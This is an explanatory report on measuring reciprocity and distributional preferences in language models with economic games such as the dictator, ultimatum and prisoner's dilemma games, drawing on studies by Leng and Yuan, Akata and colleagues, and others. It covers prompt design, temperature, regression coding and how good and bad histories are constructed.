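# Measuring Reciprocity and Distributional Preferences in Language Models with Economic Games

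## Economic games and the two kinds of social preference they measure

An economic game is a small decision problem in which the players' choices determine how much money or how many points each of them receives. Economists use these games to find out how much people care about what others get. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

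*Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) uses a typical test. The model is told that it will play two rounds with a stranger, Person A. In the first round, A could choose either 400 points for each player or 600 for A and 200 for the model. The model is then told either that A gave up 200 points so that the model would have 400, or that A took the 600 and left the model with 200. In the second round, the model chooses between 400 points each and a split of 600 for itself and 200 for A. (Other versions use different combinations of 0, 200, 400 and 600 points.) Leng and Yuan repeat the second round several times for each of A's moves and count how often the model picks the split that gives A more. If it does so more often after the generous move than after the greedy one, they call the difference reciprocity.

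Companies can use language models to make decisions that divide money or favours between people, so they have a practical reason to measure the models' social preferences. Leng and Yuan test three cases in which a model decides on someone else's behalf. In one, it sets the commission that a brand pays an online influencer. In another, it is a streaming service's chatbot and decides how many free hours a customer gets after a 24-hour outage. Some versions of the chatbot prompt add that the customer has praised the firm on social media. A firm would want to know in advance whether praise leads the model to give more hours, since it may never have told the model to reward praise. Some social scientists are interested because they hope to use models as cheap substitutes for human subjects, which works only if good and bad treatment change a model's choices roughly as they change people's.

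### Four games

In the dictator game, the simplest of these games, one player picks a division and the other has to accept it. The dictator can divide a sum freely in the traditional version, but chooses between only two divisions in the versions most relevant here. The recipient has done nothing beforehand and cannot respond afterwards, so a dictator who gives points away is not returning a favour or trying to earn one.

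In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division, and the responder either accepts it or rejects it, in which case both players get nothing. A generous offer may therefore reflect only a fear of rejection. Rejections are ambiguous too, because a responder who turns down a low offer may dislike the unequal outcome or may want to punish the proposer. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) separated these motives by asking people to choose between 800 for the other player with 200 for themselves, and nothing for both players. When the other player had made no move, none of the 36 people asked chose nothing for both. When the other player had first passed up an even split of 500 each, 9 percent of 32 people did. Charness and Rabin treat this small effect as limited evidence about why people reject offers in the full game.

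In the trust game, the first player may send money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to send back. Charness and Rabin point out that responders' returns are typically consistent with how people share in dictator games, where there is no favour to return. Money sent back may therefore reflect a general willingness to share, even though it looks like gratitude.

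In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The example payoffs below list your own points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), but two cooperators earn 3 each while two defectors earn only 1 each. Researchers often repeat the game so that players can respond to earlier rounds. Repetition makes cooperation harder to interpret, because a selfish player may cooperate now so that the other player cooperates later. Defection is also ambiguous. When both players know the number of rounds, a purely self-interested player defects in every round, so a player who defects after a betrayal may be retaliating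 or may have planned to defect anyway. A dictator game with a single earlier move avoids most of these problems, because the dictator's choice ends the game and can't bring a later reward.

### Distributional preferences and reciprocity

Distributional preferences are the way a player weighs its own payoff against another's when nothing has happened between them. Reciprocity is a change in that treatment: better after the other player has acted well, worse after the other has acted badly. Charness and Rabin put both into one formula for a player B who decides what A and B receive:

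B's utility = w × (A's payoff) + (1 − w) × (B's payoff)

The weight w equals ρ when B is ahead of A and σ when B is behind. Both values fall by θ if A has misbehaved. ρ and σ represent distributional preferences, and θ represents reciprocity. The formula has no term for kindness by A.

In a fit to 903 choices by human subjects, the weight was about 0.42 for a player who was ahead and close to zero for one who was behind, and misbehaviour by the other player lowered it by roughly 0.11. In the opening case, an even split is worth 400 to B at any weight. Taking 600 and leaving A 200 is worth 0.42 × 200 + 0.58 × 600 = 432 with no history, and 476 after A has misbehaved, when the weight is 0.31. The average B leans towards the selfish option in both cases but leans further after bad treatment, and only the size of that shift measures reciprocity.

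This is why a single kind choice is weak evidence about which preference produced it. Suppose two models both pick the even split 80 percent of the time after a generous move. After a greedy move, the first model still picks it 80 percent of the time, but the second does so only 20 percent of the time. The first model is generous but does not reciprocate. Leng and Yuan therefore measure distributional preferences in separate runs, where the prompt includes the sentence "Person A has no choice in this game", and use the answers to estimate how strongly different features of the payoffs affect the model's choices.

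Reciprocity can be direct or indirect. In the direct form, A's earlier move helped or hurt the player who is now choosing. In the indirect form, it helped or hurt somebody else. For example, the model, as Person C, reads what A did to Person B and then divides points with A. The first versions of Leng and Yuan's paper also used "indirect reciprocity" for passing a kindness on to someone new and for helping others to earn a good reputation. Their revision uses the term only for responding to a person who has treated a third party well or badly. Comparing the two forms helps separate reciprocity from a wish to even up the totals, because a player whom A has harmed directly is also poorer than A and may favour itself for that reason alone, while a witness has lost nothing.

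### How a model plays

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program samples a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. To have a model play a game, the experimenter writes the rules, the history of play and a question in a single text, called the prompt, and reads the model's choice from its response.

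In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) have models play games of ten rounds. In each round, they send the model a prompt that describes the payoffs in sentences, lists both players' answers and scores from any earlier rounds, and ends with a question. The model has no other information about earlier rounds. They call the two options F and J, so that words such as "cooperate" and "defect" cannot suggest an answer, and they accept only a single token in reply.

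In their prompt, Leng and Yuan first ask the model to imagine it is a participant in a laboratory experiment with an anonymous partner, earning $5 for taking part and more depending on the decisions. They then describe the game and ask for brief step-by-step reasoning, followed by "B1" or "B2" between markers that a script can find. No money is paid and there is no partner. The experimenter writes Person A's move into the prompt, so it is easy to change that move and hold everything else fixed.

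The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how much they vary. Before each draw, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model answers B1 with probability 60 percent and B2 with probability 40 percent at temperature 1. At 0.8 the split is about 62 to 38, at 0.2 it is about 88 to 12, and at 0 the model answers B1 every time. Akata and colleagues use temperature 0. Leng and Yuan use 0.2 for their main results but switch to 1.0 when they map out the model's possible lines of reasoning, to preserve the model's own distribution of answers.

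The share of prosocial choices (choices of the option that gives the other player more) therefore depends on the settings used. At low temperature, a mild leaning tends to look like a firm one. The arithmetic above is exact only for a one-token answer. When the model writes out its reasoning first, chance also affects every word of that reasoning, so the effect of temperature on the final choice is harder to predict. Leng and Yuan repeated their tests at a temperature of 0.8 and report that the results held.

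Five runs of one prompt can only measure a rate in steps of 20 percentage points, so most of the precision comes from pooling many payoff combinations. For reciprocity, Leng and Yuan keep only the 120 combinations in their grid where one option gives the other player more and the chooser the same or less. Running each combination five times under each of two histories gives the 1,200 runs they report for each model. In 48 of the 120 combinations, the chooser receives the same payoff from either option.

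### From human subjects to language models

Economists used this method with people before researchers applied it to language models. Charness and Rabin ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley in 1998 and 1999, because they thought the standard games confounded a dislike of inequality with a wish to retaliate. To separate the two, they held player B's two options fixed and varied only what player A had done beforehand. In one set of games, B could choose either 400 for each player or 750 for A and 375 for B. The second option gave A 350 more and B 25 less.

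| What A did first | Share of B's who made the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| Nothing (A had no move) | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley |
| Gave up 725 to 800 for itself, which would have left B with 0 | 38% in two Barcelona games, 39% in Berkeley |
| Turned down 550 for each player | 7% in Barcelona, 18% in Berkeley |

In Barcelona, the rate of sacrifice was 31 percentage points higher after the kind history than after the selfish one. The top row gives the baseline, where A had not treated people in any way. People whom A had treated kindly sacrificed slightly less often than this baseline, so in this game the whole gap comes from the selfish history. Charness and Rabin call this pattern "concern withdrawal", meaning that people stop making sacrifices for someone who would not make one for them.

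The result changes when the kind option costs B nothing. When B's chose between 400 each and 750 for A with 400 for B, 69 percent chose the larger total with no history, 94 percent after a generous move by A, and 67 percent after a selfish one. A's generosity made B's more likely to choose the larger total, but selfishness had almost no effect. The samples were small (26 and 36 people), and the no-history group was in Berkeley while the other two were in Barcelona, although a similar no-history choice in Barcelona gave nearly the same figure. If models behave at all like this, a score that pools choices where kindness is free with choices where it is costly will mix two different responses. The kind option is free in two-fifths of Leng and Yuan's payoff combinations.

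*Group Identity and Social Preferences* (Chen and Li, 2008; final version 2009) reused 21 of these games and added three variants. Chen and Li sorted the games in which A moved first by whether A's decision showed good or bad intentions, and analysed rewards and punishments separately. To study the effect of group membership, they divided students at the University of Michigan into groups, in some sessions by a taste for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. People were about 19 percent more likely to reward a member of their own group for good behaviour and 13 percent less likely to punish one for bad behaviour. The cost of punishing had a much larger effect, with an increase of 100 tokens, worth a dollar, cutting the likelihood of punishment by 32 percent.

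Language models had already played some of the classic games when Leng and Yuan first posted their paper in December 2023. Akata and colleagues mention two one-shot games, a dictator game that Horton ran with GPT-3 and an ultimatum game by Aher and colleagues. The early versions of Leng and Yuan's paper concentrated on GPT-4. The revision covers eight models that OpenAI, Meta and Mistral released in 2023 and 2024. Newer systems have since overtaken all eight. The revision defines reciprocity as the share of prosocial choices after a good history minus the share after a bad one.

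The adaptation differs from the original human experiments. In those, B committed to an answer before learning what A had done, knowing it would count only if A had let B decide. The model is told that A has already moved. The human A treated B well or badly by passing up a fixed payoff to let B decide, whereas Leng and Yuan's Person A makes a complete allocation and the model then faces its mirror image. Leng and Yuan also ran choices in which A has no move, but used them to estimate distributional preferences. Their reciprocity score compares only the good history with the bad one, so on its own it cannot separate a reward for kindness from a penalty for selfishness.

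## Measuring how a model divides payoffs before any history

If researchers test a model only after another player has treated it kindly, they can mistake general generosity for reciprocity. They therefore need a baseline measurement of how the model divides payoffs before the players have interacted.

The baseline also shows at which payoffs a history could change the model's choices. A model that always shares with strangers can't share more often with someone helpful, and one that never shares can't share less often after an insult. If either model's answers stay the same, the history may have no effect on it, or the researcher may have picked payoffs that already settled its answer.

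### The grid of choices

Leng and Yuan measure the baseline with a dictator game that has two options, B1 and B2. Each option sets one payoff for Person A and one for the model, and each payoff is 0, 200, 400 or 600 points. The four possible payoffs for each player make 16 allocations, and pairing each allocation with each of the other 15 gives 240 ordered pairs. Running each pair five times at a temperature of 0.2 gives the 1,200 runs that Leng and Yuan report for each model.

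"Ordered" means every choice appears twice, with the labels B1 and B2 swapped. Some models may tend to answer "B1" whatever the payoffs are. With the swap, this tendency favours each allocation equally often, so it does not look like a preference for either.

The 240 pairs differ a lot in how much they can reveal.

| What distinguishes the two options | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| One option gives both players more | 72 |
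| Only the model's own payoff differs | 48 |
| Only A's payoff differs | 48 |
| One option gives A more and the model less | 72 |

In the 120 pairs of the top two rows, a selfish player and a player who wants the largest total choose the same option. The model has to give something up to benefit A in only 72 pairs. Leng and Yuan's reciprocity runs use only the bottom two rows, so their baseline and their reciprocity score come from different mixes of choices. The closest comparison would be the share of prosocial choices on the 120 pairs in those two rows with no history. Their data include these no-history runs, but they summarise the baseline with a regression.

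### Coding four motives

A linear regression estimates how much each of several factors shifts an outcome when the others stay fixed. Here the outcome is the model's answer, coded +1 for B1, −1 for B2 and 0 in the rare case of no choice. Leng and Yuan use four factors, each of which equals +1 if it favours B1, −1 if it favours B2 and 0 if it favours neither:

- Self-interest favours the option that pays the model more.
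- Competition favours the option that puts the model further ahead of A, or less far behind.
- Difference aversion favours the option with the smaller gap between the two payoffs, whoever is ahead.
- Social welfare favours the option with the larger total.

The regression is then

answer = β₀ + β_I × self-interest + β_C × competition + β_D × difference aversion + β_W × social welfare + error

The constant β₀ measures any habit of answering "B1". A player that always took the higher payoff for itself, and chose at random when its own payoffs were equal, would have a coefficient of 1 for self-interest and 0 for each of the other three factors.

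The case that opened this report shows how the coding works. B1 gives 400 to each player, and B2 gives 200 to A and 600 to the model.

| Factor | Under B1 | Under B2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest (the model's payoff) | 400 | 600 | −1 |
| Competition (the model's lead) | 0 | 400 | −1 |
| Difference aversion (the gap) | 0 | 400 | +1 |
| Social welfare (the total) | 800 | 800 | 0 |

A model that picks B1 here goes against self-interest and competition, and the only factor on its side is a dislike of gaps.

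This coding records the direction of each motive but not its size. Suppose the selfish option gives the model 600 and A nothing. In one scenario the alternative gives the model 400 and A 600, and in another it gives the model 200 and A 600. The sacrifice is twice as large in the second scenario, but both scenarios have the same codes (−1, −1, +1, +1). Researchers therefore can't use the coefficients to determine how large a sacrifice would make a model stop giving.

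The factors also overlap, because all of them are calculated from the same four payoffs. An option with a higher payoff for the model often increases its lead over A and the total payoff too. Across the 240 pairs, self-interest has a correlation of 0.59 with both competition and social welfare. In 92 pairs, these three factors all favour the same option, so the model's choice can't show which of them mattered. The regression can still separate them using the other pairs, but less precisely. The overlap makes the standard error on self-interest about 1.8 times as large. Difference aversion has no correlation with the other three factors on this grid, so the overlap doesn't make its estimate less precise.

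### Putting weights on the payoffs

Charness and Rabin's utility function keeps the sizes of the payoffs by weighting A's payoff by w and B's own by 1 − w. In the case above, 400 each has a utility of 400 at any weight, and the selfish option has a utility of 200w + 600(1 − w), or 600 − 400w. B shares when w is above 0.5, because B loses one point for every point A gains.

The threshold depends on how much B gives up for each point A gains. If the selfish option left A with nothing, sharing would take 200 points from B and give A 400, and B would share at any weight above one-third. A model that shares in this game but not in the original one has a weight between one-third and one-half. By varying this ratio, a researcher can estimate how much a model values the other player's payoff, which sign coding does not allow.

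The formula also shows how a history can reverse a choice. Take a player with a weight of 0.6. The selfish option is worth 360 to it, so it shares. If A has misbehaved and the weight drops by 0.2 to 0.4, the selfish option is worth 440 and the player takes the 600. The same penalty would have no visible effect on a player whose weight started at 0.9, who would still share, or at 0.4, who would take the 600 in both cases. All three players penalise misbehaviour equally, but this scenario reveals it in only one of them. (The penalty of 0.2 is for illustration. The human estimate of roughly 0.11 would reverse this choice only for weights between 0.5 and about 0.6.)

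Leng and Yuan's four motives correspond to ranges of the weight w, which can take one value when B is ahead of A and another when B is behind. A selfish player has a weight of zero in both positions. A competitive player has negative weights and would pay to make A poorer. A player who dislikes gaps between payoffs has a positive weight when ahead and a negative one when behind. A player who cares about the total payoff has a positive weight in both positions.

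The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simpler function in 1999 that covers only the dislike of gaps:

utility = own payoff − α × (how far the other player is ahead) − β × (how far one is ahead oneself)

Economists often call α envy and β guilt. In the running case, taking the 600 is worth 600 − 400β, so the player shares when β is above 0.5. The threshold is the same as before because β plays the role of the weight when ahead. The two functions disagree about players who are behind. In the Charness and Rabin experiments, most people choosing without any history preferred 750 for the other player and 400 for themselves to 400 each. A player with any envy would have chosen 400 each, so the Fehr–Schmidt function can't account for that majority.

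### The eight early models

Leng and Yuan tested two OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), four Meta models (LLaMA 2 13B and 70B, and LLaMA 3 8B and 70B), and two Mistral models (Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B). "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The study's results are now mainly of historical interest.

Most of the eight models had a self-interest coefficient below 1, and all except LLaMA 2 13B moderately favored the larger total payoff. The competition coefficient was close to zero in most models. Difference aversion reached about 0.4 to 0.5 in LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral, but was weaker overall than self-interest and social welfare. Leng and Yuan conclude that most of the models are not purely self-interested. A self-interest coefficient below 1 is weak evidence for this, because careless answers also lower it, and a model that answered entirely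 at random would score 0. The positive social welfare coefficients are better evidence, since random answers would not produce them.

The larger or newer GPT and Mistral models were less self-interested than the smaller or older ones, while the larger or newer LLaMA models were more self-interested. Leng and Yuan suggest that training to match human preferences made the GPT and Mistral models more considerate, and that Meta's version of this training made the LLaMA models more goal-oriented. They don't test either explanation, and the GPT and Mistral trends are each based on two models.

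They then repeated the baseline with one extra sentence telling the model whether A belonged to its own group. They created the groups in four ways: by the colour of a slip drawn from an envelope, by a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, by hometown, and by school. Two group conditions and four methods raised the number of runs from 1,200 to 9,600 per model. In the regression, they multiplied each of the four factors by a variable that equals 1 when A is in the model's group, to measure how much each motive strengthens or weakens towards group members.

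The coefficient on social welfare rose by 0.19 for GPT-4 and by 0.40 for LLaMA 3 70B, and self-interest fell substantially in both. The coded answer runs from −1 to +1, a range of two, so these increases raise the probability of choosing the larger total by about 10 and 20 percentage points, respectively, if the other factors stay fixed. LLaMA 2 70B and LLaMA 3 8B shifted in the same direction, but by less.

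Group effects of this size complicate the measurement of reciprocity. If a prompt describes a kind player in terms that also suggest a shared background, the model may be responding to the background rather than the kindness. Researchers should therefore give the other player the same description in every history. Group effects may also depend on the setting. In one of Leng and Yuan's practical cases, the model is a team leader who divides a $1,000 bonus with an equally deserving colleague. A shared affiliation did not significantly change how GPT-4 or LLaMA 3 70B divided the bonus. However, GPT-4 offered more free hours to streaming customers who had a tie to the company.

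### Even splits in the dictator game

More recent work lets the model propose any division. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested ten models whose parameters are public. The model offers the other player a share of a pot of money. If the other player refuses, the model keeps the whole pot, so it has no selfish reason to offer anything.

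Cook and colleagues described the game in three ways and collected about 120 answers per model. The figures below are the expected offers from their regressions, as a percentage of the pot, when the prompt does not ask for a rationale.

| Model | Advises the player | Is the player, addressed as "you" | Takes the role of "Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 |
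| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OLMo 2 and Phi 4 offer about half in every version, and Gemma 3 offers nothing in any of them. The other four models in the table change their offers by at least 18 points when the description changes but the payoffs don't. A single baseline makes little sense for Mistral Small 3.2 or Llama 4 Scout. Any comparison between offers made before and after a history has to use the same description of the model's role in both.

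As a check on understanding, eight of the ten models (all except the two Llama 4 models) also played a "pie game", in which the other player picks which of the two shares to take. Selfish and fair-minded players should both offer an even split in this game, and all eight models came close to it. Gemma 3 offered about half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game, so its answers depend on the rules. OLMo 2 offered about half in both. It may value equality or just answer "half" to any question about dividing money, and these two games can't distinguish between them.

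Cook and colleagues also fitted a version of the Fehr–Schmidt function, with one penalty for keeping more than the other player (greed) and another for receiving less (envy). They swap the usual letters for the two penalties. They add random noise, so better offers are more likely but not certain. They report the estimates as logarithms. Converted back, the greed penalty is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. They compare these with human estimates from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, which convert to about 0.42 for one penalty and 0.49 for the other, and conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do.

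The direction of this result is more reliable than the estimated sizes. In the paper's formula, the value of an offer changes in a straight line up to an even split and in another straight line beyond it. We can estimate from the offers how steep each line is relative to the noise. This gives two quantities, but there are three unknowns (greed, envy and the amount of noise), so different combinations of the three predict exactly the same offers. The data can still show whether the greed penalty is above one-half, because the value rises towards an even split only if it is. The penalty is above one-half for eight models, and both human figures are below one-half, so the comparison holds even if the labels on the human figures are swapped.

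Changing the story weakened the models' preference for equality. In one version, a currency trader decides what discount to offer an institutional buyer and, as in the dictator game, earns the most by offering nothing. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero, and other models' offers generally moved in the same direction. A dictator-game baseline is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave in a trade. The change doesn't prove that the original preference was an illusion, because people also give less when the recipient seems more distant.

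Telling the model to answer as a particular person had less effect. Cook and colleagues used 60 invented people with varied ages, jobs and home towns. Differences between these people explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6 percent in each of the other six models. Changing the model's internal activity directly worked better. The researchers took pairs of prompts that asked for either a "rationally optimizing" or a "fair and equitable" agent, calculated how the model's internal activity differed between them, and added or subtracted that difference while the model was answering. Offers moved towards zero or towards half, depending on whether they added or subtracted it. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 made more equal offers.

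### Offers that the other player can refuse

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) gave six models the ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. They varied the amount from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or an AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share the model would accept.

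| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |

People offer slightly more than 40 percent on average. Araujo and Uhlig describe offers above half as an "altruistic mode" and suspect that it comes from training models to be helpful and polite. But the models may simply be misjudging risk, with no particular concern for the other player, since many of their explanations describe refusal as the main danger. In one, Mistral 7B advises a person to keep $1 and give away $9 so that the other player will be sure to accept. The fear of refusal looks exaggerated, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, which offers 44 percent on average but would accept 10 percent (right-hand column). These data can't show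 how much of an offer is generosity and how much is caution.

Araujo and Uhlig also calculate how much of the achievable payoff the models give up as proposers. They assume that a person refuses anything below 25 percent and that an AI refuses anything below the model's own average minimum. Any offer under the threshold counts as a total loss, so the measure rises when a model offers too little as well as when it offers too much. The large losses they report are evidence against payoff maximisation, but only weak evidence of how much a model cares about the other player.

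Gemma 3 27B appears in both studies. It offered nothing in the dictator game and 23 percent on average in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse, which suggests that its ultimatum offers are mostly strategic. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ and Araujo and Uhlig ran a compressed version of the model. Strategy also does not easily explain why Gemma 3, when playing for itself with $10 at stake, offered about 50 percent to an AI but only 11 percent to a person, even though people are known for refusing low offers.

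The two studies agree more closely about the model's role. Llama 3.3 70B offered 72 percentage points less when it advised a person than when it played for itself. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.2 3B also offered less as advisers, by 5 to 13 points, while Gemma 3 and Mistral 7B showed no significant difference. This resembles the low offers that the Mistral Small and Llama 4 models made as advisers in the dictator game. One possible reason is that an adviser gives away its user's money, whereas a model playing for itself has no use for the money. Leng and Yuan's main prompts always make the model the player, so their results may overstate how generous the same models would be on a user's behalf.

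The studies disagree about whether the size of the stakes matters. In the ultimatum game, four of the six models offered a smaller share as the amount grew, and Llama 3.2 3B's offer fell by 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase. GPT-5 mini's share did not change, and Gemma 3's rose. Cook and colleagues found no meaningful effect of the pot in the dictator game, but they measured the effect per dollar, which can easily miss a change that comes with each tenfold increase. Changing the dollar value of a point also barely moved Leng and Yuan's coefficients. Stakes may matter mainly when the other player can refuse, since a small share of $10,000 is harder to turn down than the same share of $10.

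## Writing the good and bad histories

Once researchers know how a model divides points with a stranger, they can add a history, which can be as short as one sentence about what Person A did, and see whether the division changes. But the history can also change who is richer, which answer the model has just read, and whether the model could gain later by being kind. Each of these can alter the model's choice on its own, so most of the design decisions below are meant to vary only A's conduct.

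### What makes an act good or bad

An act is kind or unkind only in comparison with what the player could have done instead. Leng and Yuan therefore show the model both of A's options before telling it which one A took. In every pair, one option gives the other player more and gives A the same or less. A's choice counts as good if A takes that option and bad otherwise. The rule excludes pairs in which one option is better for both players, because A would pick that option out of self-interest and the choice would show nothing about how A treats people.

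The rule also excludes pairs in which the other player gets the same amount either way, which leaves 240 − 72 − 48 = 120 scenarios from the baseline grid. Helping is free in 48 of these 120 scenarios and costly in the other 72.

The model faces the same choice A faced, with the roles reversed, so when helping is free for the model, it was also free for A. The two groups of scenarios therefore contain different kinds of history.

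| | Helping is free (48 scenarios) | Helping is costly (72 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Good history | A left the model with more and lost nothing | A gave up points to leave the model with more |
| Bad history | A left the model with less and gained nothing | A earned more by leaving the model with less |
| The model's choice | Whether to give A more at no cost | Whether to give up points so that A gets more |

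A bad history describes spite in scenarios where help is free and ordinary self-interest in those where it is costly. If a model responds more strongly when help is free, it may be because A's behaviour was more spiteful or because the response costs less. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying A's options and the model's options independently.

Researchers should at least report the free and costly scenarios separately. Suppose a model makes the prosocial choice 80 percentage points more often after a good history than after a bad one when help is free, but only 10 points more often when it is costly. Its pooled score is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38 points. A model with a gap of 38 points in both kinds of scenario gets the same pooled score, although its willingness to help when help is costly depends much more on how A behaved.

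The costly group also mixes clear cases with doubtful ones. In 22 of the 72 scenarios, the generous option takes more points from the chooser than it gives the other player. In the most extreme, A would give up 600 points for the model to gain 200. In eight of the 72, the "bad" act is an even split, such as A choosing 400 points each over 200 for itself and 600 for the model. Few people would call either kind of refusal misbehaviour, and including such cases probably shrinks the measured gap between good and bad histories.

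A history should also make clear that A acted on purpose. In one variant of their repeated prisoner's dilemma, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player can sometimes make mistakes, so a single defection could have been an accident.

### Harm to the model or to someone else

In Leng and Yuan's two-round direct design, Person A's earlier choice affects the model. In the three-player indirect design, that choice affects Person B, who takes no further part, and the model responds as Person C.

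When A's earlier choice affected a third party, B, the model has no loss of its own to make up, but A may still have gained. In the 72 costly scenarios, a selfish A holds more points than a generous one would, so a model that dislikes inequality, playing as Person C, might take the larger share for that reason. In the 48 free scenarios, A earns the same either way, and only B's payoff depends on A's choice. If the model still treats a selfish A differently from a generous one, it can't be evening up its own total with A's, so these scenarios are the cleanest test of reciprocity in the grid.

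Researchers can also give the other player a reputation based on how it has treated third parties. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) have a model play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. The prompt lists the stranger's recent moves, such as C C C D C, where C means cooperate and D means defect. It also gives a public score, which adds one for each cooperation and subtracts one for each defection (+3 in this example). The 1,000 trials are spread roughly evenly across scores from −5 to +5, and ten more trials show neither moves nor score. Using a range of scores instead of just two extreme histories lets researchers check whether cooperation rises steadily with the score.

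This score counts every defection as bad, even one against a player who had defected first. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a short record, which covers only the co-player's own recent rounds, with a longer one that adds the recent rounds of that player's earlier partners, and of their partners. The longer record gives the model a better chance of telling a betrayal from a punishment. In theory, this extra context helps sustain cooperation, but six models achieved 32 percent of the possible gain from full cooperation with the shorter record and 23 percent with the longer one. The reported margins (14 and 10 points) are too wide to show that context does harm, but the result gives no reason to add it. Leng and Yuan's design avoids the problem because A moves first, so nobody can have provoked A.

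In Leng and Yuan's practical cases, the histories describe conduct instead of points. The influencer has posted positive or negative comments about the brand's own product (direct) or about other brands' products (indirect). These prompts are closer to real uses but worse at isolating reciprocity, because a brand has a commercial reason to pay more to someone who speaks well of its products. The streaming case includes praise for the firm or for other firms but no criticism, so it can measure rewards but not penalties.

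### One reported move or many rounds

Reporting a single move by the other player has an advantage because the model has not acted yet. A longer history of a repeated game must also include the model's own earlier moves. If the researcher invents those moves, the model might never have chosen them, and its next answer may follow from them rather than from the other player's conduct.

Longer histories give more evidence about the other player, since nine selfish choices in a row are less likely to be a whim than one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and lists every earlier round in the prompt. Jung and colleagues use 30 rounds to test direct reciprocity.

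Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so nine rounds can produce 4⁹ = 262,144 different histories. Researchers can't collect enough games to study each one, so they often sort rounds by the other player's last move alone. Affonso, for example, computes how often a model cooperates right after its opponent cooperates and right after its opponent defects. This method treats a first defection after eight rounds of cooperation the same as a ninth defection in a row.

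Tewolde and colleagues show the model only the last three rounds. This keeps the prompt short, but a betrayal drops out after three rounds. A model that then cooperates again may look forgiving even though it has no record of the betrayal. They also tried windows of two and four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. The length made little difference when the model kept the same partner. When partners changed every round, the model cooperated more with shorter windows, which they call counterintuitive.

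### Told histories, scripted opponents and live play

In a told history, the researcher describes what the other player did. In live play, the history comes from a game between the model and another model or a person. A scripted opponent falls between the two, because the game really takes place but the opponent follows a fixed rule.

The table below defines the main scripts. Its last two columns, calculated from the rules, give the share of rounds in which each script cooperates once any effect of the opening moves has passed.

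| Script | Rule | Against a model that always cooperates | Against a model that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | 100% | 100% |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | 0% | 0% |
| Defect once | Defects in round 1, then always cooperates | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects once, then always defects | 100% | 0% |
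| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperates first, then repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after 0 or 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Strong generosity | Always cooperates after a cooperation; after a defection, cooperates with probability 18% if it had itself cooperated and 36% if it had defected | 100% | 31% |
| Strong extortion | Never cooperates after a defection; after a cooperation, cooperates with probability 69% if it had itself cooperated and 54% if it had defected | 64% | 0% |

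Akata and colleagues use the first three scripts, and Affonso's scripts include tit-for-tat and grim trigger. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) mentions two softer variants: a trigger strategy that punishes only for a limited time, and generous tit-for-tat, which occasionally cooperates after a defection.

The bottom two rules in the table come from Jung and colleagues, who also use a milder version of each. They took all four rules from Hilbe and colleagues' experiment with people. A player following the extortionate rule cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, but takes most of the benefit. Against a model that always cooperates, the extortionate player averages about 3.7 points a round and the model 1.9. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, so the extortionate player gains three times as much over that level as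 the model does.

The model would still do worse by always defecting, which earns it only 1 point a round. Against strong generosity, always cooperating earns 3 points and always defecting about 2.2. A player that knew the rules and cared only about its total would therefore cooperate with both opponents, except perhaps near the end. Jung and colleagues measure how much more often a model cooperates with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. A large difference is hard to explain as well-informed profit-seeking, because the model loses points when it refuses to cooperate with an extortioner. The model may be punishing the extortioner, or it may have failed to detect that the extortioner responds to cooperation.

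The main advantage of told histories is that researchers can assign them at random. They can give the same model the same scenario with a good history in some runs and a bad one in others, and the model's behavior doesn't affect which it gets. Any systematic difference in its choices must then come from the text of the history.

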